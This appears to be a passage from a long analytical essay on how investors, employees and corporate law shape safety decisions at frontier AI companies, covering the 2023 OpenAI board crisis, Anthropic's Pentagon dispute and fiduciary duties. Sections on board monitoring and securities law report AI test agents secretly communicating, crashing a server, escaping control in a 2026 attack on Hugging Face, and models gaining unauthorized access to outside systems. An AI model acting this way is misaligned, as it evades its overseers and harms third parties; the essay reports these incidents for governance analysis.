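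OpenAI's directors had expected its structure to protect them. Tasha McCauley, one of the four who dismissed Altman, testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

### Five days in November 2023

On the evening of Thursday, November 16, the directors told Murati, by then the chief technology officer, that they were about to dismiss Altman. She was to become interim chief executive. Besides McCauley, the directors were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

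The directors told Altman at noon on Friday that they were removing him. Murati had called Nadella 10 to 15 minutes earlier. OpenAI (2023) said publicly, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, as did the head of research and several other researchers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would leave too.

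According to later testimony, one of the directors' grievances was that Toner and McCauley learned from social media in 2022 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. McCauley called this "extremely concerning", while Toner said she was used to the board being poorly informed. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a research preview built on existing technology, and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

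On Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea, and by that evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ OpenAI's staff. They were ready to register it on Monday. Microsoft estimated that hiring all 770 employees would cost about $25 billion, including the value of the OpenAI shares they would give up by leaving. The estimate was nearly twice what Microsoft had pledged to invest in OpenAI and averaged about $32 million per employee.

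Altman went back to OpenAI's offices on Sunday, but the directors refused to reinstate him. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night, Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them.

By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press (2023) could not confirm that every signature was genuine. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever apologized for his part in the dismissal. The other three directors held out, and a person familiar with the negotiations said they were prepared to find out whether the employees would really quit.

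While negotiating his return on Tuesday, Altman asked Microsoft's leaders about possible new directors. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, as GeekWire reported after the court released the names. Nadella opposed Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and testified that he objected to both candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the next year.

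Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Its president, Brad Smith, thought Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, was too unpredictable for the board. Altman was willing to accept Summers and asked whether Microsoft could too. Late that night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a board of Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, a technology executive. Altman did not regain his board seat until the following year, after an outside review.

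### Why the directors dismissed him

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the directors and Altman had stopped trusting each other, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss Altman, but that they had acted hastily and without a full inquiry, and that his conduct did not require his removal.

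If WilmerHale is right, investors did not overturn a decision to slow down or withhold a model. But OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's review, and the firm's client was a board that existed because Altman had returned. Fried and Reiter believe the directors acted at least partly because of OpenAI's safety mission. The two accounts can be reconciled, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them will also struggle to oversee safety.

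### What made the board give way

Microsoft could have threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing capacity, but GeekWire's accounts of the documents and testimony describe no such threat. Carrying one out would have hurt Microsoft too. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI" and had diverted scarce computers from its own AI teams to support it. During the crisis, he tried to assure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, according to Courthouse News.

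The computers and the license probably mattered more because they made Microsoft's job offer attractive. Researchers who moved there could expect enough computing capacity, and Microsoft already had rights to technology they had developed. Few other employers could have offered either. OpenAI's directors had one source of contractual leverage, the power to end Microsoft's access to future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, few people would have believed such a declaration.

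The job offer made it less risky for employees to leave together. Someone who quits alone loses colleagues, may lose valuable shares and has to find a new employer. Each person risks much less if hundreds can move to the same company and receive compensation for their shares. Gulf News reported that, in their letter, employees wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Microsoft's offer strengthened a revolt that had already begun on Friday, two days before Nadella's announcement, when some employees resigned and others threatened to follow.

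Nadella described the offer as defensive, and testified that he did not want to hire the team but that the worst outcome would be for its members to join a competitor. Microsoft was a defendant when he said this, so he had reason to play down its role. His explanation is still plausible, since hiring everyone would have cost $25 billion and a working OpenAI was already making money for Microsoft.

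Other investors pressed for Altman's return more openly. Thrive Capital, a venture fund, led their efforts, and Vinod Khosla, an early backer, called on Shear to resign. Some investors considered suing, but they would have had a weak case. Usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains. OpenAI's contracts had also told investors that its mission came first. By Monday night, the investors had not persuaded the remaining directors.

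Thrive also had influence over the employees' money because it was leading a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale had been due to close as early as the following month. Employees could see that they might lose the chance to sell, even without a threat from Thrive. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was going ahead again as soon as Altman returned.

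No one knows how many employees signed for the money. They wrote in their letter that the directors had "undermined our mission and company", and many were probably loyal to Altman or angry at an unexplained decision. Some may have signed because nearly everyone around them had. All of these motives favored signing, so employees did not have to choose between their savings and their loyalty.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave more believable by giving them somewhere to go, but it would have been useless if they had preferred to stay under Shear. Investors without votes therefore helped reverse the board's decision, but they relied on employees who wanted the same result.

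### If Microsoft had stayed neutral

If Microsoft had continued to supply computing capacity but had offered no jobs and taken no side, the directors would have had a better chance of holding out, since three of them were still resisting on Monday despite the job offer. Some of the 747 employees might not have signed the letter if it had meant finding work on their own.

But OpenAI's employees would have had little trouble finding other jobs. An OpenAI investor said rivals were "crawling all over" its staff, and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, offered to match researchers' pay. OpenAI's remaining executives had also urged the board to resign, according to the employees' letter. Altman could have founded a competitor, one of the outcomes Nadella said he feared, and his supporters at other investment firms might have funded it. The directors could have kept control of OpenAI and still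 lost many of the people who made it valuable.

The directors probably would have had to compromise even if Microsoft had stayed neutral, though on better terms. Even after Microsoft made its offer, they secured an investigation, kept D'Angelo on the board and kept Altman off it for several months. Without that offer, they might have chosen more of the new directors themselves or had more time to explain their decision. But the exhibits come largely from Microsoft's side of the negotiations and contain little evidence of why the last three directors changed their minds between Monday and Tuesday.

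Better preparation might have helped the directors who dismissed Altman more than Microsoft's neutrality would have. WilmerHale found that they did not expect the dismissal to destabilize the company. They had given Murati less than a day's notice and never won over senior staff. Nadella called their handling of it "amateur city". If they had first gathered evidence and lined up a successor whom employees respected, they might have kept Altman out despite Microsoft.

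### Did Microsoft choose the new board?

Musk's lawyers argued that the messages about new directors showed how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it had no seat. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. GeekWire called Microsoft's role "something closer to a shadow veto". Summers joined the board despite Smith's doubts, and most of the people Microsoft favored did not join, but neither of the two candidates Nadella opposed got a seat.

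Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for OpenAI's board had a background in safety. Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed directors mature enough to ensure it "doesn't blow up". His answer suggests that investors with billions of dollars at stake may favor stability over expertise in AI's dangers when they help choose a board, though it does not mean he wanted unsafe products.

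### From the observer seat to the 2025 reorganization

During the crisis, Nadella said publicly that "surprises are bad" and that OpenAI's governance would have to change (Jones, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing*, 2023). Microsoft then pushed for a place on the board and received a non-voting observer seat. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that OpenAI had made "significant progress" and that the seat was no longer needed (Axios, *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board*, 2024). Competition authorities were also examining such partnerships more closely at the time (ABC News, *Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat*).

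Microsoft kept its veto after leaving OpenAI's boardroom. In 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a change it wanted so that it could raise more money. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that his company had "zero voting rights" but that its approval rights covered this change. OpenAI also had to complete the reorganization by the end of the year to receive a large investment led by SoftBank.

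OpenAI and Microsoft had to agree on how much of the new corporation Microsoft would own. Microsoft's bankers valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while OpenAI's bankers valued it at $353 billion. A capped claim is a larger share of a less valuable company, so the lower estimate would have favored Microsoft. The companies settled on 32.5 percent, which fell to 27 percent after SoftBank invested. When the deal closed in October 2025, that stake was worth about $135 billion, according to People Matters.

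OpenAI removed the limit on Microsoft's returns and promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud work. Within a week, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

| Microsoft's rights | November 2023 | After October 2025 | By May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Main supplier, with special rights to OpenAI's business | $250 billion of promised sales; no right of first refusal | OpenAI can offer all its products through any cloud provider |
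| OpenAI's technology | License; OpenAI's board could end access to future models by declaring artificial general intelligence | License until 2032 whatever happens; only an independent panel can make the declaration | License no longer exclusive |
| Financial return | Limited profits | About 27% of the company, without a limit | OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments reportedly limited to $38 billion |
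| Board | No seat | No seat | No seat |
| Changes to structure | Veto | Not public | Not public |

Microsoft's ability to block the reorganization is a clearer example of power without votes than the 2023 crisis. It depended only on a 2019 contract and OpenAI's need for money, whereas Microsoft's influence in 2023 depended on angry employees and a hurried job offer. Microsoft used its power to block the reorganization to secure an ownership stake, rights to OpenAI's technology, and sales. The published terms do not require faster releases or stricter safety tests.

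The panel on artificial general intelligence removed one of the few ways OpenAI's nonprofit board could act against Microsoft, the company's largest investor. But Microsoft has less power over OpenAI than it once did. OpenAI's revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and it now buys computing capacity from several suppliers. If a future board dismissed Altman, Amazon or another supplier could offer to keep the company running, offer him a job, or both.

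### Anthropic's investors and the Pentagon

In mid-2025, Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The Pentagon later demanded that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. Officials replied that the exceptions were unnecessary because the law already forbade such uses.

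Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to reach an agreement on February 27, 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. A Pentagon official had also said Hegseth would use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to cooperate, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*.

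The contract was worth only about 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, but the label could cost the company much more. Hegseth claimed that all government contractors would have to stop using Anthropic's technology throughout their businesses, though Anthropic disputed that he had this power. Business customers provided about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and many large companies sell something to the Pentagon. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, half of it in February.

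Some of these investors quickly tried to calm the dispute, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), which relied largely on unnamed sources. Amodei discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq spoke to Anthropic's executives, and other investors called people they knew in the Trump administration. They told Anthropic they supported it but wanted it to reach a solution. Some complained that Amodei had antagonized officials, and a person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

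None of these people told Reuters that they had asked Anthropic to drop its two exceptions. Some thought it would be too damaging for Amodei to be seen giving in, because he would alienate employees and the many consumers who had started using Claude because of his stand. OpenAI's investors in 2023, by contrast, had employees on their side.

Amazon avoided siding with Anthropic in public. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Jassy declined to side with Anthropic when the dispute came up at a meeting with Hegseth. Amazon had reason to be cautious, since it sells cloud services to the government and had supplied Claude for classified work. An industry group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to Hegseth with concerns about the proposed label, but the letter did not name Anthropic.

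Investors' silence is hard to interpret, however, because one investor told Albergotti that speaking up might make matters worse, and another said that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing. Google is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but neither Reuters nor Albergotti reported what, if anything, it asked for.

Smaller investors disagreed about Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, spoke to six people who had invested in the company. Jacques Tohme of the investment firm Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't help. Six people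 cannot represent about 270 investors, especially when the largest investors have the most influence.

Anthropic kept both exceptions, continued to talk to the Pentagon and went to court after receiving the label in March. It won its unlawful retaliation claim in August but lost over a separate designation in September. Neither ruling showed whether its investors could have made it back down.

Holding firm did not hurt Anthropic's business at first. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store, and the company's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion to $19 billion in the weeks around the dispute. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and at more than $2 trillion in November. It may still have lost some customers over the dispute, but investors who expected such growth had little reason to confront Amodei.

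### How far the two cases can be compared

OpenAI's investors got what they wanted, while Anthropic's got only part of what they wanted, though they also asked for less. OpenAI's investors had a single demand, Altman's return, and feared losing everything if the directors refused. Anthropic's investors disagreed about the company's stand, and even the critics mostly asked for better diplomacy. Nobody has shown that Amazon threatened to withhold money or computing capacity, so Anthropic's refusal does not prove that it could have survived such a threat.

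Before the listing, some of Anthropic's investors still elected a director, and a large enough majority could alter the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither Reuters nor Mathews mentions anyone proposing to use these powers. Amazon and Google had no ordinary votes, but Amodei still discussed the dispute with Jassy when it threatened the company's sales.

Employees' views best explain the different outcomes. In 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff wanted what its investors wanted. In 2026, investors feared that Anthropic's staff would rebel if the company gave in. This fits the *Harvard Law Review* chapter's claim that people who can leave a company have more power than its ordinary shareholders. But it weakens the chapter's prediction that employees who own shares will push a company toward profit, because Anthropic's employees also owned valuable shares and investors still expected them to object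 to a profitable compromise.

Other explanations are possible. Altman's supporters were trying to restore a chief executive, while Anthropic's critics would have had to overrule one whose co-founders supported him. OpenAI's directors had also given employees no convincing reason for their decision, whereas Amodei had explained his in public. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

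Both disputes are also unusual because they became public. When an investor mentions a revenue target and managers adopt it, as happened at OpenAI in 2022, journalists have no confrontation to report. That target became known only because Musk's lawsuit forced the companies to hand over private records, and no comparable case has exposed Anthropic's records. Investors may therefore have more everyday influence than either dispute suggests.

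Neither company's directors were trying to hold back a finished model that investors wanted to sell. OpenAI came closer to that in September 2026, when it delayed a model over safety concerns, but the messages between its executives and investors that month are still private.

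## Whether the law makes directors put returns first

Directors at most frontier AI companies could delay a model with little risk of losing a lawsuit, because judges seldom second-guess a decision about when to release a product. Many directors nevertheless believe that the law requires them to maximize profit. Such a requirement could allow investors who cannot outvote a cautious board to defeat it in court.

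Directors owe two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves. The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs these duties, and Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are all incorporated in Delaware.

### What courts have said about profit

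People who think directors must maximize profit often cite Dodge v. Ford Motor Company, which Michigan's Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and said he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. The judges wrote that a business exists primarily for its stockholders' profit and ordered the company to pay out about $19 million. But they let Ford build an expensive new plant because they did not consider themselves business experts. The ruling does not bind Delaware's courts.

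Delaware's best-known ruling on the subject is eBay v. Newmark, from 2010. The classified advertising site craigslist charged for very few of its ads. eBay owned 28 percent of it, and the two men who controlled the rest adopted a defense that would have penalized eBay for buying more shares. They argued that it protected craigslist's culture of public service, but did not show that this would benefit shareholders financially. The judge struck down the defense because directors of an ordinary for-profit company cannot openly aim not to increase its value for shareholders. He did not order craigslist to charge for more ads.

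An AI company's board can usually avoid craigslist's mistake by explaining how caution helps the business. Weiss points out that the law lets directors protect other people's interests as a means to long-term shareholder value, and that an unsafe model can lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and tighter regulation. Some scholars he cites think courts can enforce the duty to shareholders only against directors who admit to ignoring it, though others disagree.

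The rule is stricter when a board sells the company for cash. In Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes (1986), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors who have decided to sell must seek the best price, since the shareholders will have no stake in the company afterward. Revlon's directors had favored one bidder partly to protect the company's lenders. An ordinary AI company's board would have similar trouble accepting a lower cash offer from a buyer it considered more careful. But directors have no general duty to sell, and delaying a model does not trigger the rule.

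Delaware's courts review everyday decisions under the business judgment rule, presuming that directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest acted properly. To overcome this presumption, shareholders must show bad faith, such as an intentional neglect of duty, or a decision so irrational that it wasted the company's assets. A large financial loss is not enough. In 2006, Delaware's Supreme Court cleared Disney's directors over a contract that paid the company's president about $130 million when he left after 14 months.

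Delaware also lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. A director who holds shares in a rival that would gain from a delay has much less protection, because this conflict of interest raises a question of loyalty.

Investors in private companies rarely sue over products. Weiss explains that venture funds want a reputation for being friendly to founders, and that most cases concern funding rounds or sales in which some investors lose out. Startups can also ask investors to promise not to sue. Delaware's courts have upheld such promises when they are narrow and reasonable, but the promises do not protect directors who deliberately breach their duty of loyalty. Even when the legal risk is small, a board may release a model because it wrongly believes it must.

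### Public benefit corporations

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. The statute does not rank these interests or assign them weights. Directors meet this duty if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

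A PBC's board can therefore openly give up some profit for the public, which craigslist's directors could not do. But the same deference protects a board that releases a model early, as long as it gives some consideration to the public's interests. Like Weiss, some scholars think the PBC form adds little to the protection directors already have, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

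Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit much easier to bring. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, 2 percent was worth $7.6 billion. At the November offering price of $83, an investor needed about 24,100 shares to reach $2 million. A pension fund could sue, arguing that Anthropic neglects safety, or a hedge fund could argue that it neglects profit, and courts would apply the same deferential standard to both.

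Under the statute, directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because the company affects them or because they have an interest in its public benefit. A hospital that lost money in an AI-assisted cyberattack could sue the company for negligence, but not for balancing the three interests badly. Weiss knows of no reported Delaware case in which shareholders sued to enforce a PBC's social mission.

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), while Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are ordinary corporations. Musk's xAI registered as a PBC in Nevada in 2023 but had dropped the status by May 2024. It could do so quietly because it was a private company with few owners. At most companies, the people who control the votes can also drop the status.

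### Ignoring safety warnings

Shareholders have a better chance of winning if directors ignore evidence that the company is breaking the law. In 1996, a Delaware judge reviewed a settlement at Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. He wrote that directors must try to set up a system for reporting such problems to them. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the idea ten years later. Directors now breach their duty if they make no real effort to create a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Because courts treat this as bad faith, a charter clause that excuses carelessness does not protect them.

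These cases are hard to win, but courts have let two about physical safety proceed. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no process for keeping itself informed about food safety. In 2021, a judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 Max aircraft killed 346 people, and the case settled for $237.5 million. Model safety is about as central to an AI company as aircraft safety is to Boeing.

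The main obstacle is that the duty covers violations of law more clearly than danger. After hackers broke into products of the software company SolarWinds in 2020, a judge dismissed a suit against its directors because shareholders had not shown that the board knowingly let the company break the law. Directors who ignored a warning about a dangerous but lawful model could use the same defense.

New safety laws weaken that defense. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and penalizes those that don't follow it. Directors who knowingly let a company violate its framework would be letting it break the law. But OpenAI's framework for this law mostly covers models it has released, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the company's restructuring. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved unreleased models.

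OpenAI's employees missed several warnings before that attack. In May, some noticed that agents from supposedly separate tests were communicating. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests didn't need to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

To connect these mistakes to the board, a shareholder would have to show that it knew of them or had made no effort to hear about mistakes of this kind. The public does not know whether anyone told the safety committee. Directors who let the same thing happen again would have a weaker excuse. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

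Even then, any damages would go to OpenAI, because shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf. Microsoft or SoftBank would have to sue the directors of a business they still want to succeed. Law firms can more easily find a shareholder willing to sue at a listed company.

### What companies tell investors about safety

Shareholders can also sue under federal securities law. Rule 10b-5 forbids false statements and misleading omissions about anything important to a buyer or seller of shares. Investors must show that the company's managers knew a statement was false or were reckless about whether it was true, and that the investors lost money when the truth came out. Courts usually dismiss a vague statement, such as that a company takes safety seriously, as sales talk, but a statement that the company monitors every test is specific enough to be proved false.

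Warnings can also mislead investors if they describe something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed, without mentioning the flaw. A federal appeals court revived the resulting lawsuit in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. AI companies could make the same mistake. According to Not For Private Gain, models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, so neither company should describe such an accident as hypothetical.

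California's case shows what investors might allege. The state accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped. If that is true, people who bought OpenAI shares because of those assurances might have a claim, but each would probably have to prove that they relied on the assurances. Buyers of listed shares can usually argue instead that a false statement distorted the market price for everyone, which makes Anthropic and SpaceX easier to sue.

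Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors about danger, so a company that accurately tells investors it will take large risks does not defraud them by taking those risks. Managers can also protect themselves by promising less, so the threat of lawsuits may make safety commitments vaguer.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule on safety than PBC directors normally do. While OpenAI was planning its restructuring, Not For Private Gain warned that the usual PBC duties would not put OpenAI's charitable mission first unless the company's charter changed them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, secured such a change before agreeing not to object to the restructuring.

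On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests or "any other interest", according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On other matters, such as prices or advertising, they apply the usual three-way balance. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regretted that the stricter rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where profit and the mission may also conflict.

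OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security issue, so a board that released a model early might classify the decision as commercial and weigh shareholders' returns. The rule also does not require the board to delay releases. OpenAI's leaders have argued that the world is safer if many people have access to AI and can prepare for its dangers, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who sincerely believed this could vote for an early release without considering profit.

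The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release or order the company to reduce the model's risks. Under the agreement with California, the committee is also to have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, but the contract that defines this right is not public. In practice the right may amount to a veto, since releases do not need the committee's approval in advance.

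Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best available evidence that the arrangement works, although he did not say how long the delays lasted or how much they cost. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee, whose members work part-time, has its own staff.

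Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, which divides their duties, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners. They must serve only the mission at Foundation meetings, but at company meetings they must usually consider shareholders as well. The Foundation will also receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could give the Foundation a reason to favor speed. However, a six-month delay would matter little to a 15-year target unless OpenAI permanently fell behind its rivals.

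People harmed by a PBC cannot sue to enforce its directors' duties, but Delaware's attorney general could sue the OpenAI Foundation's directors if they let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. Under Delaware law, she represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general can take disputes over his agreement with OpenAI to a court in San Francisco, and must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give up control of the company.

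Neither state has yet publicly tested these powers in court. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. On November 16, California sued the Foundation and the company under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, whether or not it has made such promises. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

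### SpaceX and Texas law

SpaceX is an ordinary corporation in Texas, where the legislature wrote the business judgment rule into a statute in 2025. Shareholders of a listed Texas company who sue its directors for breach of duty must show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Texas judges have to follow the statute, while Delaware's judges developed their version of the rule case by case and can adjust it.

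Texas also lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of the shares, that shareholders must own before they can sue on the company's behalf. If SpaceX used this option, Alphabet and the investment firm Valor would be the only outside investors known to have held enough shares to sue alone. Delaware does not let a company's charter or bylaws keep claims about directors' duties out of Delaware courts, so as a Delaware company SpaceX could not have required arbitration of such claims.

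These rules protect SpaceX's directors whether they delay a model or rush it. Texas courts have also developed much less law on the duty to monitor, so shareholders could not count on a ruling like the one against Boeing's directors.

### A six-month delay

Suppose testers find that a finished model could help criminals attack computer networks. The board delays its release by six months, and the company's shares fall by a fifth. If the company had been worth $2 trillion, shareholders would lose $400 billion on paper. If they want a return of 10 percent a year, the delay alone would account for a fall of only about 4.7 percent, so they must also expect the company to lose customers or fear that it has deeper problems.

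| Company | Who could sue the directors | Ground | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet or Meta (ordinary Delaware corporation) | Any shareholder, on the company's behalf | Bad faith or waste | Very poor, unless the directors had a conflict of interest or disclaimed any benefit to shareholders |
| Anthropic (listed PBC) | Shareholders with 2% of the shares or $2 million worth | Failure to balance the three interests | Very poor, even if the directors openly put the public first |
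| OpenAI (private PBC with a mission-only rule on safety) | Shareholders with 2% of the shares | The delay was not really about safety, so the directors should have balanced the three interests | Almost none if the danger was the real reason |
| SpaceX (listed Texas corporation) | Any shareholder, or only those with up to 3% if the company requires it; in arbitration | Fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law | Almost none |

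The size of the fall would make little difference to these claims. A court would ask whether the directors had read the test results, discussed the cost of waiting and acted without a conflict of interest. A written record of that discussion would protect them even if the danger later turned out to be small.

Shareholders would have a much better case if managers had misled them. If the board decided to delay the model and a week later the chief executive told investors it was on schedule, people who then bought shares could sue under federal securities law. The fall in the share price would help them prove their loss. At SpaceX they would have to take the claim to arbitration. The directors could avoid this risk by announcing the delay promptly.

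If the board instead released the model on time and criminals used it to shut down hospitals, more people could sue. The hospitals might claim negligence, and shareholders might claim that the company had hidden the test results. In Delaware, shareholders could also accuse the directors of ignoring a warning, though the shareholders would probably have to show that the release broke a law. At OpenAI, the attorneys general could ask why the safety committee had not stopped the release.

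## Whether large funding rounds leave room to slow down

Even when directors can lawfully delay a model, the company has to pay its bills during the delay. Large funding rounds should make caution easier, because a company with more money in reserve can wait longer. But investors expect growth in return for their money, and Anthropic, whose finances are now public, has promised its suppliers far more than it has raised.

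Financial pressure can push a company to move faster in three ways. Investors who expected faster growth may sell their shares or pay less in the next round. Some contracts provide money, or offer it on cheaper terms, only if the company meets a condition. Compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years, fall due whether or not the company has a new model to sell. Managers have less room to delay these payments than to disappoint shareholders, because a supplier can insist on payment by a fixed date.

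### From capped returns to uncapped shares

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It expected to set lower limits for later investors. Microsoft's projected return of $92 billion on $13 billion, for example, was about seven times its investment.

The cap on returns gave OpenAI's early investors little reason to be patient, because they gained from every rise in the company's value until they reached it. By 2024, new investors wanted the cap removed. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that October at a valuation of $157 billion. It never published the contract, but according to press reports, the investors could ask for their money back or renegotiate the price if OpenAI did not reorganize as a more conventional company within two years.

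In the next round, in spring 2025, SoftBank agreed to provide OpenAI with up to $40 billion. It planned to pass $10 billion of that on to other investors, leaving the $30 billion that jeanne-s counts as SoftBank's own offer. SoftBank itself disclosed that the total would fall by half, to $20 billion, if OpenAI had not reorganized by December 31, 2025.

Other buyers were also betting on the reorganization. In September 2025, Weber and Renbarger wrote in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* that recent private share sales valued OpenAI at $500 billion, up from $300 billion in March, but that much depended on the reorganization. Anthropic did not face this uncertainty, and had just expanded a planned $5 billion round to $13 billion.

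OpenAI completed the reorganization in October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. Afterward, the Foundation held about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent, with no cap on returns for any of them.

As far as is publicly known, the funding conditions of 2024 and 2025 concerned OpenAI's structure and did not require it to release a model by a set date. But they put a deadline on its talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The deadline may have helped the officials insist that the Foundation stay in control, because OpenAI stood to lose billions if the talks ran late.

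### OpenAI's rounds of 2026

In February 2026, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised OpenAI a combined $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Other investors brought the round to $122 billion in March, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion including the new money. The round's investors got about 14 percent of the company. The round would have covered OpenAI's expected 2026 shortfall of about $25 billion almost five times over.

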